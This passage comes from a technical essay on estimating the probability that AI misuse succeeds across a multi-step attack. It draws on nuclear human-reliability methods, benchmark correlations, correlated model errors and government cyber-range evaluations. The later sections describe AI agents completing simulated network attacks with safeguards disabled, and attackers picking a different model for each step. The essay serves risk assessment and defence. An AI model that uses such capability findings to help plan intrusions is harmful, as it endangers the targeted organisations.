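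Another of their examples is a person checking a tax return. Repeating the same sums in the same order has high dependence on the original work, because the person may misread the same badly written digit again. Adding each column from the bottom up has low dependence. If the person waits a day and starts again, dependence is about zero for arithmetic but still high or complete for interpreting an ambiguous instruction. By the same reasoning, an attacker who asks an AI model to repeat a task may catch a slip but not a misunderstanding.

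Sometimes analysts understand a task well enough to skip the levels. Swain and Guttmann consider a technician who calibrates three instruments and has a 1% chance of setting up the test equipment wrongly. After a wrong setup, the technician will certainly miscalibrate the first instrument. Having to adjust the second one too should arouse suspicion 90% of the time. A technician who still suspects nothing will miscalibrate the third:

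0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001

The estimate is a thousand times what three independent errors at 1% each would give, because it follows the shared cause through the tasks.

Not everyone favors erring on the high side. In 2005 the NRC published a simpler method called SPAR-H. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H* assumes that analysts should not expect to apply dependency often, and advises against overusing it.

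### The evidence behind the levels

Swain and Guttmann called their values "interim" and openly based much of the handbook on their own judgment. They considered a logarithmic scale for the levels, but for two tasks with a basic probability of 0.003 each, low dependence then gave a joint probability of only 0.00004, which they thought unrealistic. They also tried levels of about 25%, 50% and 75%, but decided that the lowest was too far from independence. They settled on 5%, 15% and 50% because the results seemed believable, so an analyst can't cite believable results as evidence that the levels are correct.

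Yang and Park say that the levels have no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. They made a first attempt to estimate dependence from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they compared the number of students who failed both with the number who failed the first. Their estimates of *a* ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level.

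These figures probably exaggerate the typical dependence. Each rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the published table lists only pairs with a joint failure. The estimate for any other pair would have been zero. Yang and Park also assumed a basic error probability of 0.001, although the students failed some actions much more often. In one pair, the chance of failing the second action was 53% after failing the first, compared with 33% overall. Using 33% as the baseline would cut the estimated dependence from 53% to 30%. Yang and Park avoided the observed rates because those might already include the effects of earlier errors. They describe the analysis as preliminary.

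Dependence seemed weaker when the two actions used different parts of the display, but stronger when they required different kinds of thinking, perhaps because a diagnosis and the action that follows from it are a single task.

### Floors under the joint probability

Even with dependence included, the calculated probability of a long chain of errors can be so small that few analysts believe any crew is that reliable. For example, four errors that each have a basic probability of 0.001, with low dependence between successive errors, have a joint probability of about one in eight million.

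Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, trace the usual remedy, a minimum value, to an NRC guide. The guide suggests that the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence should not be below about 0.00001 without justification, because analysts can't rule out causes their models omit, even a heart attack in the control room. Later guidance sometimes lowers the minimum to 0.000001. Presley and colleagues found no consensus on which value to use or how to use it.

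They do see good reasons for a floor, which keeps important accident sequences in the analysis and protects against poor treatment of dependence. The original suggestion may have been meant to prompt a second look, but many analysts have treated it as an absolute limit. Used that way, it gives the same probability to a sequence with two or three chances of recovery as to one with four or five, and doesn't show the plant how to improve.

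Applying a floor can also count the same cause twice. If two combinations of errors are both set at the floor of 0.00001, the calculation adds them to get 0.00002. But if the floor represents the chance of a heart attack that would cause both combinations, the correct total is still 0.00001.

Both floors are far below the plain product of 0.00032 in the five-step example, so neither would change it. An AI misuse estimate would need a floor justified on its own grounds, such as the chance that an attacker gets expert help with every step.

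### The NRC's newer guidance

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), published by the NRC, gives a method for identifying why one error would make another more likely. Analysts check whether two actions share any of five things: a function or system, a period of time, personnel, a location, or a procedure. If they share none, the errors are independent. Dependence is complete if a faulty procedure is likely to cause the first error, the second action uses the same procedure, and the crew has no chance to recover in between.

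In other cases, the analyst looks for specific ways in which the first error could affect the second action. It might leave the crew with a mistaken picture of the plant, use up time, or tie up equipment. Each effect has a value, d, that depends on its severity, and the analyst can discount an effect that wouldn't occur in the scenario. A quick screening calculation combines the remaining values with p, the second action's basic probability of error:

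conditional probability = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d1) × (1 − d2) × …

Suppose p is 0.001, and the first error biases the crew toward the wrong strategy (a value of 0.05) and leaves them only two to three times as long as they need (a value of 0.01). The conditional probability is then 0.060. If the first error leaves the crew with a completely wrong understanding of the situation, the 0.05 becomes 0.3 and the conditional probability rises to 0.31.

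This is the same equation as Yang and Park's version of THERP, except that the analyst builds up the degree of dependence from causes instead of choosing it from a list. It also allows for weak dependence. A single effect with a value of 0.002 raises an error probability from 0.001 to 0.003, whereas THERP's low level would raise it to 0.051. The effect of time pressure is negligible when more than four times the necessary time is available, and a relevant success between two errors breaks the dependence between them.

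Kichline and colleagues still allow for a floor where one applies. They also follow the usual practice of not lowering the estimated chance of later errors after a success. Their values therefore can't be applied directly to a misuse chain, where the analyst needs to know how much one success raises the chance of another.

### Shared failure mechanisms and Bayesian networks

In *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, Hamza (2024) judges that progress in modeling dependence has been slow since THERP. Hamza divides current methods into those that use a scale of dependence levels and those that use linked Bayesian networks, and objects that both usually treat a whole human action as one event. Diagnosis, decision and execution can fail for different reasons, so two actions may share one weakness but not another.

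Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) report in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* that traditional methods can leave analysts with tens of thousands of combinations of errors to evaluate. In the new method from EPRI, an industry institute, analysts start by looking for a single failure of thinking that could make several actions fail. They group actions only if they can describe a credible way for this to happen. They then add that failure to the fault tree as a single event, much as they would a common-cause failure of several pumps.

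The worked example has seven actions that protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps. The probability of a thinking error in each action ranges from 0.00014 to 0.027. If the errors were independent, the probability that all seven actions fail would be about three in a billion billion. One way to estimate the probability that they fail together is to use the lowest of the seven probabilities, 0.00014, which is the Fréchet upper bound and amounts to assuming complete dependence.

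EPRI recommends this shortcut mainly for groups whose probabilities differ by no more than a factor of ten. For other groups, analysts look for causes that could make every action fail. In the example, they rule out missed alarms and misread procedures, which leaves the possibility that the crew focuses on the wrong problem. EPRI assigns this a probability of 0.0005 if the crew has less than an hour, or 0.00005 if there is time for outside help to arrive. The result of 0.0005 is higher than 0.00014 because the original estimates leave out this kind of mistake.

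The method also includes the floor as a single event shared by nearly all the operators' actions after an accident begins, so the calculation doesn't count it twice. In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws but wanted more documentation of the basis for identifying the groups. The recommended probabilities are still largely judgments.

*Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) replaces fixed levels of dependence with explicit shared causes. It distinguishes causes that stay the same, such as a confusing procedure, from those that an earlier error makes worse, such as stress. In its case study, a plant loses all AC power, and workers must follow a procedure and then open steam relief valves by hand. Stress and poor teamwork can affect both tasks.

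Unlike the NRC's guidance, this method treats a success as evidence. Cheng and colleagues calculate that clear communication during the first task lowers the chance of operating the wrong component from 0.000457 to 0.000447, or about 2%. The correct reduction is smaller, because they do not divide by the overall chance of clear communication, 0.987. With that correction, the probability of high stress falls from 33.3% to 32.7% rather than 32.3%, and the probability of poor teamwork falls from 43.8% to 43.6% rather than 43.0%.

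A failure would be much stronger evidence. Using the same table, a miscommunication raises the chance of high stress from 33% to 79%, because miscommunication is rare and occurs mostly under stress. In a difficult misuse chain, success is rarer than failure. Success at the first of the five steps raises the chance of high capability from 10% to 40%, while failure lowers it only to 2.5%.

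## Benchmark data on whether skills rise together and models fail together

In the five-step example, success at one step is evidence about the others only because a highly capable model is better at every step. Benchmark scores can show whether real models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. They can also show whether different models tend to fail on the same problems, which matters if an attacker uses a different model at each step.

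### One dominant factor in benchmark scores

To find out whether skills rise together, researchers start with a table of models and their scores. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is the first component. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation across k benchmarks is:

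share = [1 + (k − 1) × r] ÷ k

With 12 benchmarks, the share is 8% if r is zero and 82% if r is 0.8.

The research organization Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variation in the data behind the index, and all its weights are positive.

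Other analyses put the share higher. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores from developers' reports and outside testers. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 leaderboard for which one company runs all the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used the same leaderboard. Krakauer also cites a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac that covered far more models.

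| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation on the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 (some are one model at different settings) | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

The shares are only roughly comparable. Instead of principal components, some researchers use factor analysis, which separates what the benchmarks have in common from the errors specific to each. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) explains that principal components mix the two.

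Researchers agree less about how many further factors there are. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variation to one factor and keeps up to two more. Zhu lists earlier studies that found three or eight factors, and notes that the number depends on both the data and the rule for keeping a factor. *ADELE technical blog* explains the differences mainly by changes in the set of models that researchers test.

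Epoch AI's second component has high weights on tasks that involve operating a computer, and negative weights on vision and very hard math. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which is why it is called "Claudiness", and the lowest was GPT-5. The component was only borderline significant, but according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), recent Claude models still do better at software engineering than their general index would predict, while the gap in math may be closing.

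These further factors add little to predictions. Zhu took four benchmarks of paid professional work or multi-step tool use, hid each in turn, and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues had already used principal components to successfully predict how models would perform, including on tasks where they act as agents.

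### Cyber and biology skills

Most of the benchmarks in these analyses test math, coding, reasoning or general knowledge, and few resemble a step in an attack. Available evidence suggests that dangerous knowledge rises along with these other skills. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with a general capabilities score and found that more capable models were rated as riskier on measures of weaponization risk. SecureBio, which tracks AI scores on biosecurity tests, reports that leading models have passed the human-expert baselines and are still improving.

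SecureBio publishes a biology index that uses the ECI method, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* includes one for cybersecurity. Neither index is a good test of whether these skills keep pace with general capability. The method places models on a single scale, which assumes that one dimension is enough. Epoch AI also scales its domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so a reader could spot a sudden jump in cyber skill but not a slow divergence over several years.

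Results on individual tests are less even. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports scores above 85% on tests of cybersecurity knowledge, but the model's strong gains on other challenges were mostly on those rated "easy" or "very easy". *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 40 challenges that each test one hacking skill and ten that require a long series of actions. The model did not solve most of the long ones. In biology, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks. An average over all the questions could therefore hide a jump in the skills that matter most.

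A shared cause has considerably less effect when one skill lags behind the others. In the five-step example, the plain product is about 100 times too low if capability affects all five steps, but 26 times too low if it affects only four.

### How release dates and selective reporting raise the correlations

New models are better than old ones at almost everything, and this alone can produce a large first component. Suppose that models from 2023 average 20 points on each of 12 tests and models from 2026 average 80. Within each year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model's score on one test says nothing about its score on another. If a researcher pools equal numbers from the two years, the correlation between any two tests is:

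r = 30² ÷ (30² + 10²) = 0.9

The first component then accounts for 91% of the variation, although no skill is linked to any other among models of the same age.

Krakauer's results fit this explanation. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. With so few models, the fall may be chance. Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, which lowered the leading factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty range for this change is also wide, from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size on an older leaderboard, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

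Gaps in the data can have the same effect. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly when they cover a wide range of release dates but few models. Developers also choose which scores to publish, and Krakauer's full table has entries for only 42% of possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI filled the gaps in its own component analysis with scores from the five most similar models, which could make a model's profile look more typical than it is. Zhu avoided this problem by using only models with scores on all 12 benchmarks, and still found a dominant factor.

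An analyst forecasting next year's models shouldn't simply remove the effect of release date. If progress is faster than expected, the next models may be better at every step, whatever the reason. Epoch AI suggests two reasons why skills rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each skill separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

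The difference matters if a developer tries to hold back one skill. Beam's developers removed material such as malware code from its training data. In a contingent world, that could leave the model weak at the steps that need this knowledge, while in a deep world, general ability might make up for much of the loss. Epoch AI proposed telling the two apart by finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether its scores follow general capability. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) comes close to such a test. Its 24 models forecast events in simulated worlds, including a strategy game and a measles outbreak, and all nine kinds of score rose with the ECI. This is some evidence for the deep explanation, though forecasting may depend on the same reasoning that ordinary benchmarks test.

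### Correlation across models and correlation across steps

A dependence correction requires knowing how much success at one step of an attack should change the estimate for the next step. A correlation between two benchmarks doesn't measure this, because it describes how models differ from each other.

The size of the first component is not enough to determine this, because researchers usually rescale every benchmark to have the same spread before analyzing it. Suppose half of all models succeed at each of five steps 19% of the time, and the other half 21%. Success rates at different steps are then perfectly correlated across models, and the first component accounts for all the variation. But the chance of completing the chain is (0.19^5 + 0.21^5) ÷ 2, or 0.000328, only 2.5% above the plain product. In the hidden-capability example, the correlation is also perfect, but the rates are 13%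 and 80%, and the plain product is about 100 times too low. The error in the plain product depends at least as much on the gap between weak and strong models at each step as on the correlation.

If the gap is large, a somewhat lower correlation makes little difference for two steps. In the hidden-capability example, the chance that both of the first two steps succeed is 0.04 + 0.04 × r, where r is the correlation between the two success rates across models. Success at the first step raises the chance of success at the second from 20% to 40% if r is 1, and to 36% if r is 0.8.

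All of this assumes that the analyst doesn't know how capable the attacker will be. Good tests of one released model at each step remove this source of dependence, which makes the correlation across models largely irrelevant, even if it is 0.9. The remaining dependence comes from what the tests don't measure, such as the attacker's own skill, the quality of the target's defenses, or a gap between test scores and performance in real attacks.

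An analyst who doesn't know which model attackers will use, or who is estimating the risk from models that don't exist yet, has to average over many possible models. The estimate then has to account for the full correlation between skills across those models.

### Independently written programs

An attacker who used a different model at each step would not depend on any single model's strengths. Software engineers once hoped for a similar benefit from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong.

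*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked program.

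The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities failed on the same cases, and about half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

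Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result came from one small problem and might not apply to others. They concluded that N-version systems might be less reliable than theory predicted, not that they were useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

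### Why some inputs defeat everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. For a particular input, two programmers chosen at random fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, it is:

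P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the plain product. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. The same identity applies to two pumps that share one uncertain failure rate, but here the shared cause is the difficulty of the input.

Even a little variation in difficulty between inputs can matter if failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, almost 99% of inputs cause no programs to fail, and the hardest inputs cause only 10% to fail. The average failure rate is about 0.0002, so two programs would fail together at a rate of about 0.00000004 if they failed independently. The correct rate is 0.000006, about 145 times higher. To reduce the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion, a system would need 17 programs instead of the five that independence implies.

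*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another, two programs can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. A shared cause then lowers the joint probability, as it did when stricter safeguards on capable models offset their greater skill.

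### Language models that fail together

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of students. It used 23 models, five systems for running them as coding agents, and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests.

In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. The ratio of 3.7 is lower than for the students, but this does not show that AI models are more diverse than people, because one poor program raised the expected count. It failed 10,469 times, and about three quarters of the 115 expected joint failures come from its failures coinciding by chance with those of other programs. Among the 18 programs written in Python, two or more failed together 419 times, compared with 24 expected.

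Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Failures still overlapped when the agent or the language changed. Of the 158 pairs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

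Studies of question answering also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong answers would have agreed 33% of the time. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

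This measure leaves out how often two models get the same question wrong. Random choice is also a low baseline, because question writers often include one especially tempting wrong answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure directly by giving math problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Chen also fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between pairs, and it predicted only 2.3%, so pairwise correlations were not enough to predict how often the whole group would fail. But 17 problems is a small number, and any errors in the answer key would make every model look wrong at once.

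Using models from different companies reduced error correlation only slightly. In a smaller group of 15 models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies on a mixed set of questions. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may not reduce joint errors much. If two models have error rates p1 and p2 and their errors have a correlation ρ, then:

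P(both wrong) = p1 × p2 + ρ × √[p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2)]

If two models each err 20% of the time, they err together 4% of the time when their errors are independent, 8.2% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.26, and 9.8% when it is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers to judge from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier that rate rose slightly. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

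### What shared errors imply for an attack

Attackers need models to succeed, so evidence about failures bears on misuse only indirectly. When two models try the same task, the two are closely connected. Joint failures above the independent rate imply an equal excess of joint successes:

P(both succeed) − P(success 1) × P(success 2) = P(both fail) − P(failure 1) × P(failure 2)

Suppose two models each fail 20% of the time. If they fail independently, they fail together 4% of the time and succeed together 64% of the time. If they instead fail together 12% of the time, they succeed together 72% of the time. The rate of joint failure triples, but the rate of joint success rises by only an eighth. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of them and right on 29%. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only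 about two independent judges.

The steps of an attack are different tasks, though. Two models may both fail a geometry problem because it is hard, but this doesn't show that if one model succeeds at writing a deceptive email, another will succeed at moving through a network. Kim and colleagues' figures are even weaker evidence of this, since they cover only questions that both models got wrong. Shared errors matter more directly when an attacker uses a second model to check the first one's work, because the second may miss the same mistake.

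For different tasks, the more relevant evidence is that models from different companies tend to improve over time. Suppose an attacker uses a separate model at each of the five steps. If the models' capability levels are independent, the chance of completing the chain falls to the plain product, 0.00032. If progress across the industry sets one level for all five, the chance remains 0.0328. An analyst who thinks the two cases are equally likely should estimate 0.0166, about 52 times the plain product.

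Switching models may also raise the marginal probabilities, because an attacker can choose the best model for each step. The increase depends on how much the models' skills differ and on whether the attacker can tell which model is best. On Chen's mixed set of questions, the best single model was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect choice of model for every question would have raised this to 96.7%. Automated methods for choosing a model achieved almost none of this gain. Choosing by type of task may be easier, since the differences between models in software engineering and math are already public.

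## Controlled tests of multi-step tasks by AI agents and people

Benchmarks measure how often models succeed at separate tasks, but not how often a single attempt succeeds at all of them, which requires testing the whole sequence. If the testers also record the result of each step, an analyst can multiply the steps' success rates and compare the product with the share of attempts that complete the sequence. A share well above the product is evidence of positive dependence between steps, but only if the success rates are marginal probabilities.

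### Which attempts to count at each step

In most tests, an attempt that fails at one step never reaches the next, so the testers must decide which attempts to count in the denominator. The table shows three such choices for the 10,000 attempts in the hidden-capability example.

| Step | Attempts that succeed | Share of all attempts | Share of attempts that reached the step | Success rate if every attempt could try the step |
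|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 800 | 8% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 533 | 5.3% | 67% | 20% |
| 4 | 412 | 4.1% | 77% | 20% |
| 5 | 328 | 3.3% | 80% | 20% |
| Product of the five rates | | 0.0000012 | 0.0328 | 0.00032 |

Dividing the number of attempts that passed each step by the number that reached it gives a conditional probability. The product of these probabilities always equals the share of attempts that finish, so the match between the two can't be used to tell whether the steps are dependent.

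Dividing each step's successes by all attempts counts an early failure again at every later step. The product of these rates is then far below the share of attempts that finish, even when the steps are independent, so this gap is not evidence of correlation either. Only the last column gives a fair comparison, and there 3.3% of attempts finish, about 100 times the plain product. To fill in that column, testers have to let every attempt try every step, for example by starting it from a prepared point. Conditional rates that rise from step to step are weaker evidence of correlation, because the later steps may be easier.

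### Results from cyber ranges

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI agents can carry out whole attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance kept rising as the models used more computing power.

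Newer models completed both ranges. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range in six of ten attempts and the other range in three of ten, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step range in three of ten. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval is 26% to 88% for six successes and 7% to 65% for three, so the two models' success rates on the 32-step range may not differ.

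If all 32 steps are necessary, a 60% completion rate implies an average conditional probability of about 98.4% per step, and a 30% rate implies 96.3%, so a small improvement at every step is enough to double the completion rate. For the 7-step range, a 30% completion rate implies only 84% per step, so the number of steps in a chain is a poor guide to its difficulty.

AISI also plots the average number of steps completed, but an average doesn't show whether the steps are linked. If every step of a 32-step range had a 96.3% chance of success, about 30% of attempts would finish, and the average attempt would complete 18 steps. The figures would be almost the same if every attempt passed the first 12 steps, 70% stopped at the thirteenth, and the rest finished. An analyst would need to know where each attempt stopped and how it would have done at the steps it never reached.

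These two ranges also leave out a source of negative dependence. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, and nobody defended it, so an early success couldn't set off an alarm that made later steps harder.

In December 2026 AISI published results for Zero Energy, a range with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, a price that would not stop many attackers from trying again. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what members of the public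 could do with the models.

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving that run out is reasonable because the model did not cause the problem. If testers also left out runs that stopped because the model had damaged its own tools, they would overstate its success rate. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

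The jump from no completions to 12 out of 12 could have come from one skill improving or from many improving together, and a count of completions can't distinguish these cases. Suppose a range has five stages, GPT-6.2 Astra always passes all of them, GPT-5.6 Sol never completes the range, and an attacker is equally likely to have either model. The attacker's chance of completing the range is 50%. If Sol fails at every stage, each stage has a marginal probability of 50%, and the plain product is 3%, about a sixteenth of the true chance. If Sol always passes four stages and always fails the fifth, the marginal probabilities are 100% for four stages and 50% for one, so the plain product is 50%, which is correct.

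Comparing scores from separate tests is also difficult. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that average success on multi-stage scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 single-skill challenges "at least once". An analyst can't multiply at-least-once rates to estimate success on a multi-step task, because a model with a 20% chance on each try would solve a challenge at least once in ten independent tries 89% of the time.

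AISI's own tests of separate skills, by contrast, have become too easy. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, although each would take a human expert eight hours or more. If those results applied to every step of a range, the model would always finish, but it failed in four of ten attempts at one range and seven of ten at the other. The separate tasks cover only some of the skills needed in an attack, and they don't test whether a model can keep track of a long plan.

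### A constant risk of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple model of how AI agents' success rates decline as tasks get longer. It uses data from METR, a research nonprofit that gave AI agents 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity and related fields. METR measures a task's length by how long a human takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

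Ord assumes that an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of work, regardless of how far it has got. If that risk is h, the chance of getting through t minutes is:

P(success) = (1 − h)^t

Let T be the length at which this equals one half. The formula then becomes:

P(success) = 0.5^(t ÷ T)

T is the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The longest task that an agent can complete with probability p is:

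T × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

For p = 80%, this is 0.32 × T, or about a third of the 50% horizon.

The model treats each minute of a task as an independent step and multiplies the probabilities of success. Its estimates don't shrink as analysts add steps, because a 60-minute task has the same chance of being completed whether an analyst treats it as one step or six. But if success early in a task is evidence that the rest will go well, the model's estimates for long tasks will be too low.

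Ord predicted that a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and first checked this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which implied an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Across models, however, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study that supplied the data, puts the 80% horizon at between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon.

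People departed further from the constant-risk model. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct figure is about 0.4%.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant-risk hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull distribution to the METR data. This adds a second number, k:

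P(success) = 0.5^[(t ÷ T)^k]

The risk is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every AI model and mostly around 0.6. The estimate for people was 0.37.

| Length of task compared with the 50% horizon | Success with constant risk (k = 1) | Success with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 84% | 74% |
| One half | 71% | 63% |
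| The same | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as long | 25% | 35% |
| Four times as long | 6% | 20% |
| Eight times as long | 0.4% | 9% |

At k = 0.6, an agent that completes the first half of a task twice as long as its horizon has a 70% chance of completing the second half (35% ÷ 50%), instead of 50%. If this holds within a single task, the two halves are positively dependent.

The data don't determine the curve at its ends. METR's log-logistic formula fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's estimate of the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Estimates of very high or very low success rates from either curve therefore depend mainly on the choice of formula.

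Limits on computing power can also distort these curves. AISI found that longer tasks generally require more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. If testers give every task the same token budget, agents may run out of tokens on long tasks, and the resulting failures look like a higher risk of error. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens would not face the same limit.

### How a mix of easy and hard tasks looks like dependence

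A falling risk across a set of tasks doesn't mean that the risk falls within any one of them. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The risk within each task is constant. For one-hour tasks, the average success rate is 50%. For two-hour tasks, it is:

(0.9² + 0.1²) ÷ 2 = 0.41

Someone who didn't know about the two kinds of task would have expected 25%. The result differs because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks by the second hour, not because it has become more reliable. In the hidden-capability example, most low-capability attempts had likewise dropped out by the later steps.

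Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant risk, or from tasks in which the risk rises. Hamilton's estimates therefore can't show how the risk changes during a task, however precise they are.

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. In the example, an easy two-hour task succeeds 81% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, so the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is:

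(0.81² + 0.01²) ÷ 2 = 0.328

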